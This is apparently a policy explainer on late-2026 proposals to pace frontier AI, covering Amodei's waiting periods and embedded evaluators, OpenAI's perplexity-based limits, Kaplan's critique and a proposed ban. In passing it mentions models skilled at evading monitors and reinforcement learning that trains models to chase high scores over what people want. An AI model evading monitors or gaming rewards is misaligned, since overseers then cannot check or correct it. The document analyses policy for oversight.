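*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI may be used to improve AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. He does not propose specific thresholds, which a qualified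 agency would set.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days and postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period could make a difference if a company discovered a cheap route through AI-assisted research, because the first powerful model could not immediately start designing its successor. It wouldn't help if a single training run went from modest ability to far beyond the human level, which Byrnes thinks is possible.

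Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing a shortcut early because they can see experiments as well as finished models. They would need to watch the small experiments closely, since a method that needs little compute could well come from them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

The proposed law has a larger gap, because it would apply only to leading companies. This limit spares small firms a lot of paperwork, and today only large companies can train the most capable models. But a cheap route would let smaller companies train them too. A law could cover developers of any size whose models pass a capability threshold, but the authorities would still have to learn that those models existed.

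Competition with China limits how long the plan could last. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without falling behind. A lead of 6 to 7 months would be shorter than the year or two he wants. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, arguing that Chinese developers would slow down too because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. An algorithm that needs little compute would make that slowdown less likely, since a shortage of advanced chips would no longer hold Chinese developers back.

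### Limits measured by text prediction

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and Altman and Brockman propose that the first test be whether people can still monitor the models.

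The main metric would be *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki reports its logarithm, the loss that researchers already use. This loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics for OpenAI had a loss of about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%), but he doesn't know what they will be.

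Unlike a compute cap, this limit on loss would still work if training took much less compute. A company that reached a loss of 0.70 with a thousandth of the usual compute would still have to stop. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee speaking personally calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

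But loss misses anything a model learns after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but warns against making loss the basis of a limit. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI:

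| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. It also would not have prevented any of the gain from reasoning training. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to get high scores instead of doing what people want.

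In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using open-weight models. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

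Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step that companies could improve later.

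Pachocki also acknowledges that loss can't fall to zero, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near the minimum, small improvements in loss may correspond to large leaps in ability. A limit that looked only slightly looser than the last could then allow a much bigger leap.

For an easy route, the most serious weakness is that a different kind of AI might not predict text at all. If a brain-like system learned mainly by acting in the world, we could infer very little about its abilities from its loss on OpenAI's code.

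Kaplan's alternatives would cover more kinds of system. He suggests testing finished models for general ability and for skill at evading monitors, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and using embedded auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Tests of ability don't depend on how a model learned, so they could catch gains from either a new form of reasoning training or a brain-like system. But the tests come after training, so a model whose ability jumped suddenly enough could cross several thresholds before anyone tested it.

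Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban could apply to a hobbyist as well as to OpenAI, but inspectors find AI developers largely by looking for their chips, and a developer who needed only one gaming PC would look like millions of other people.
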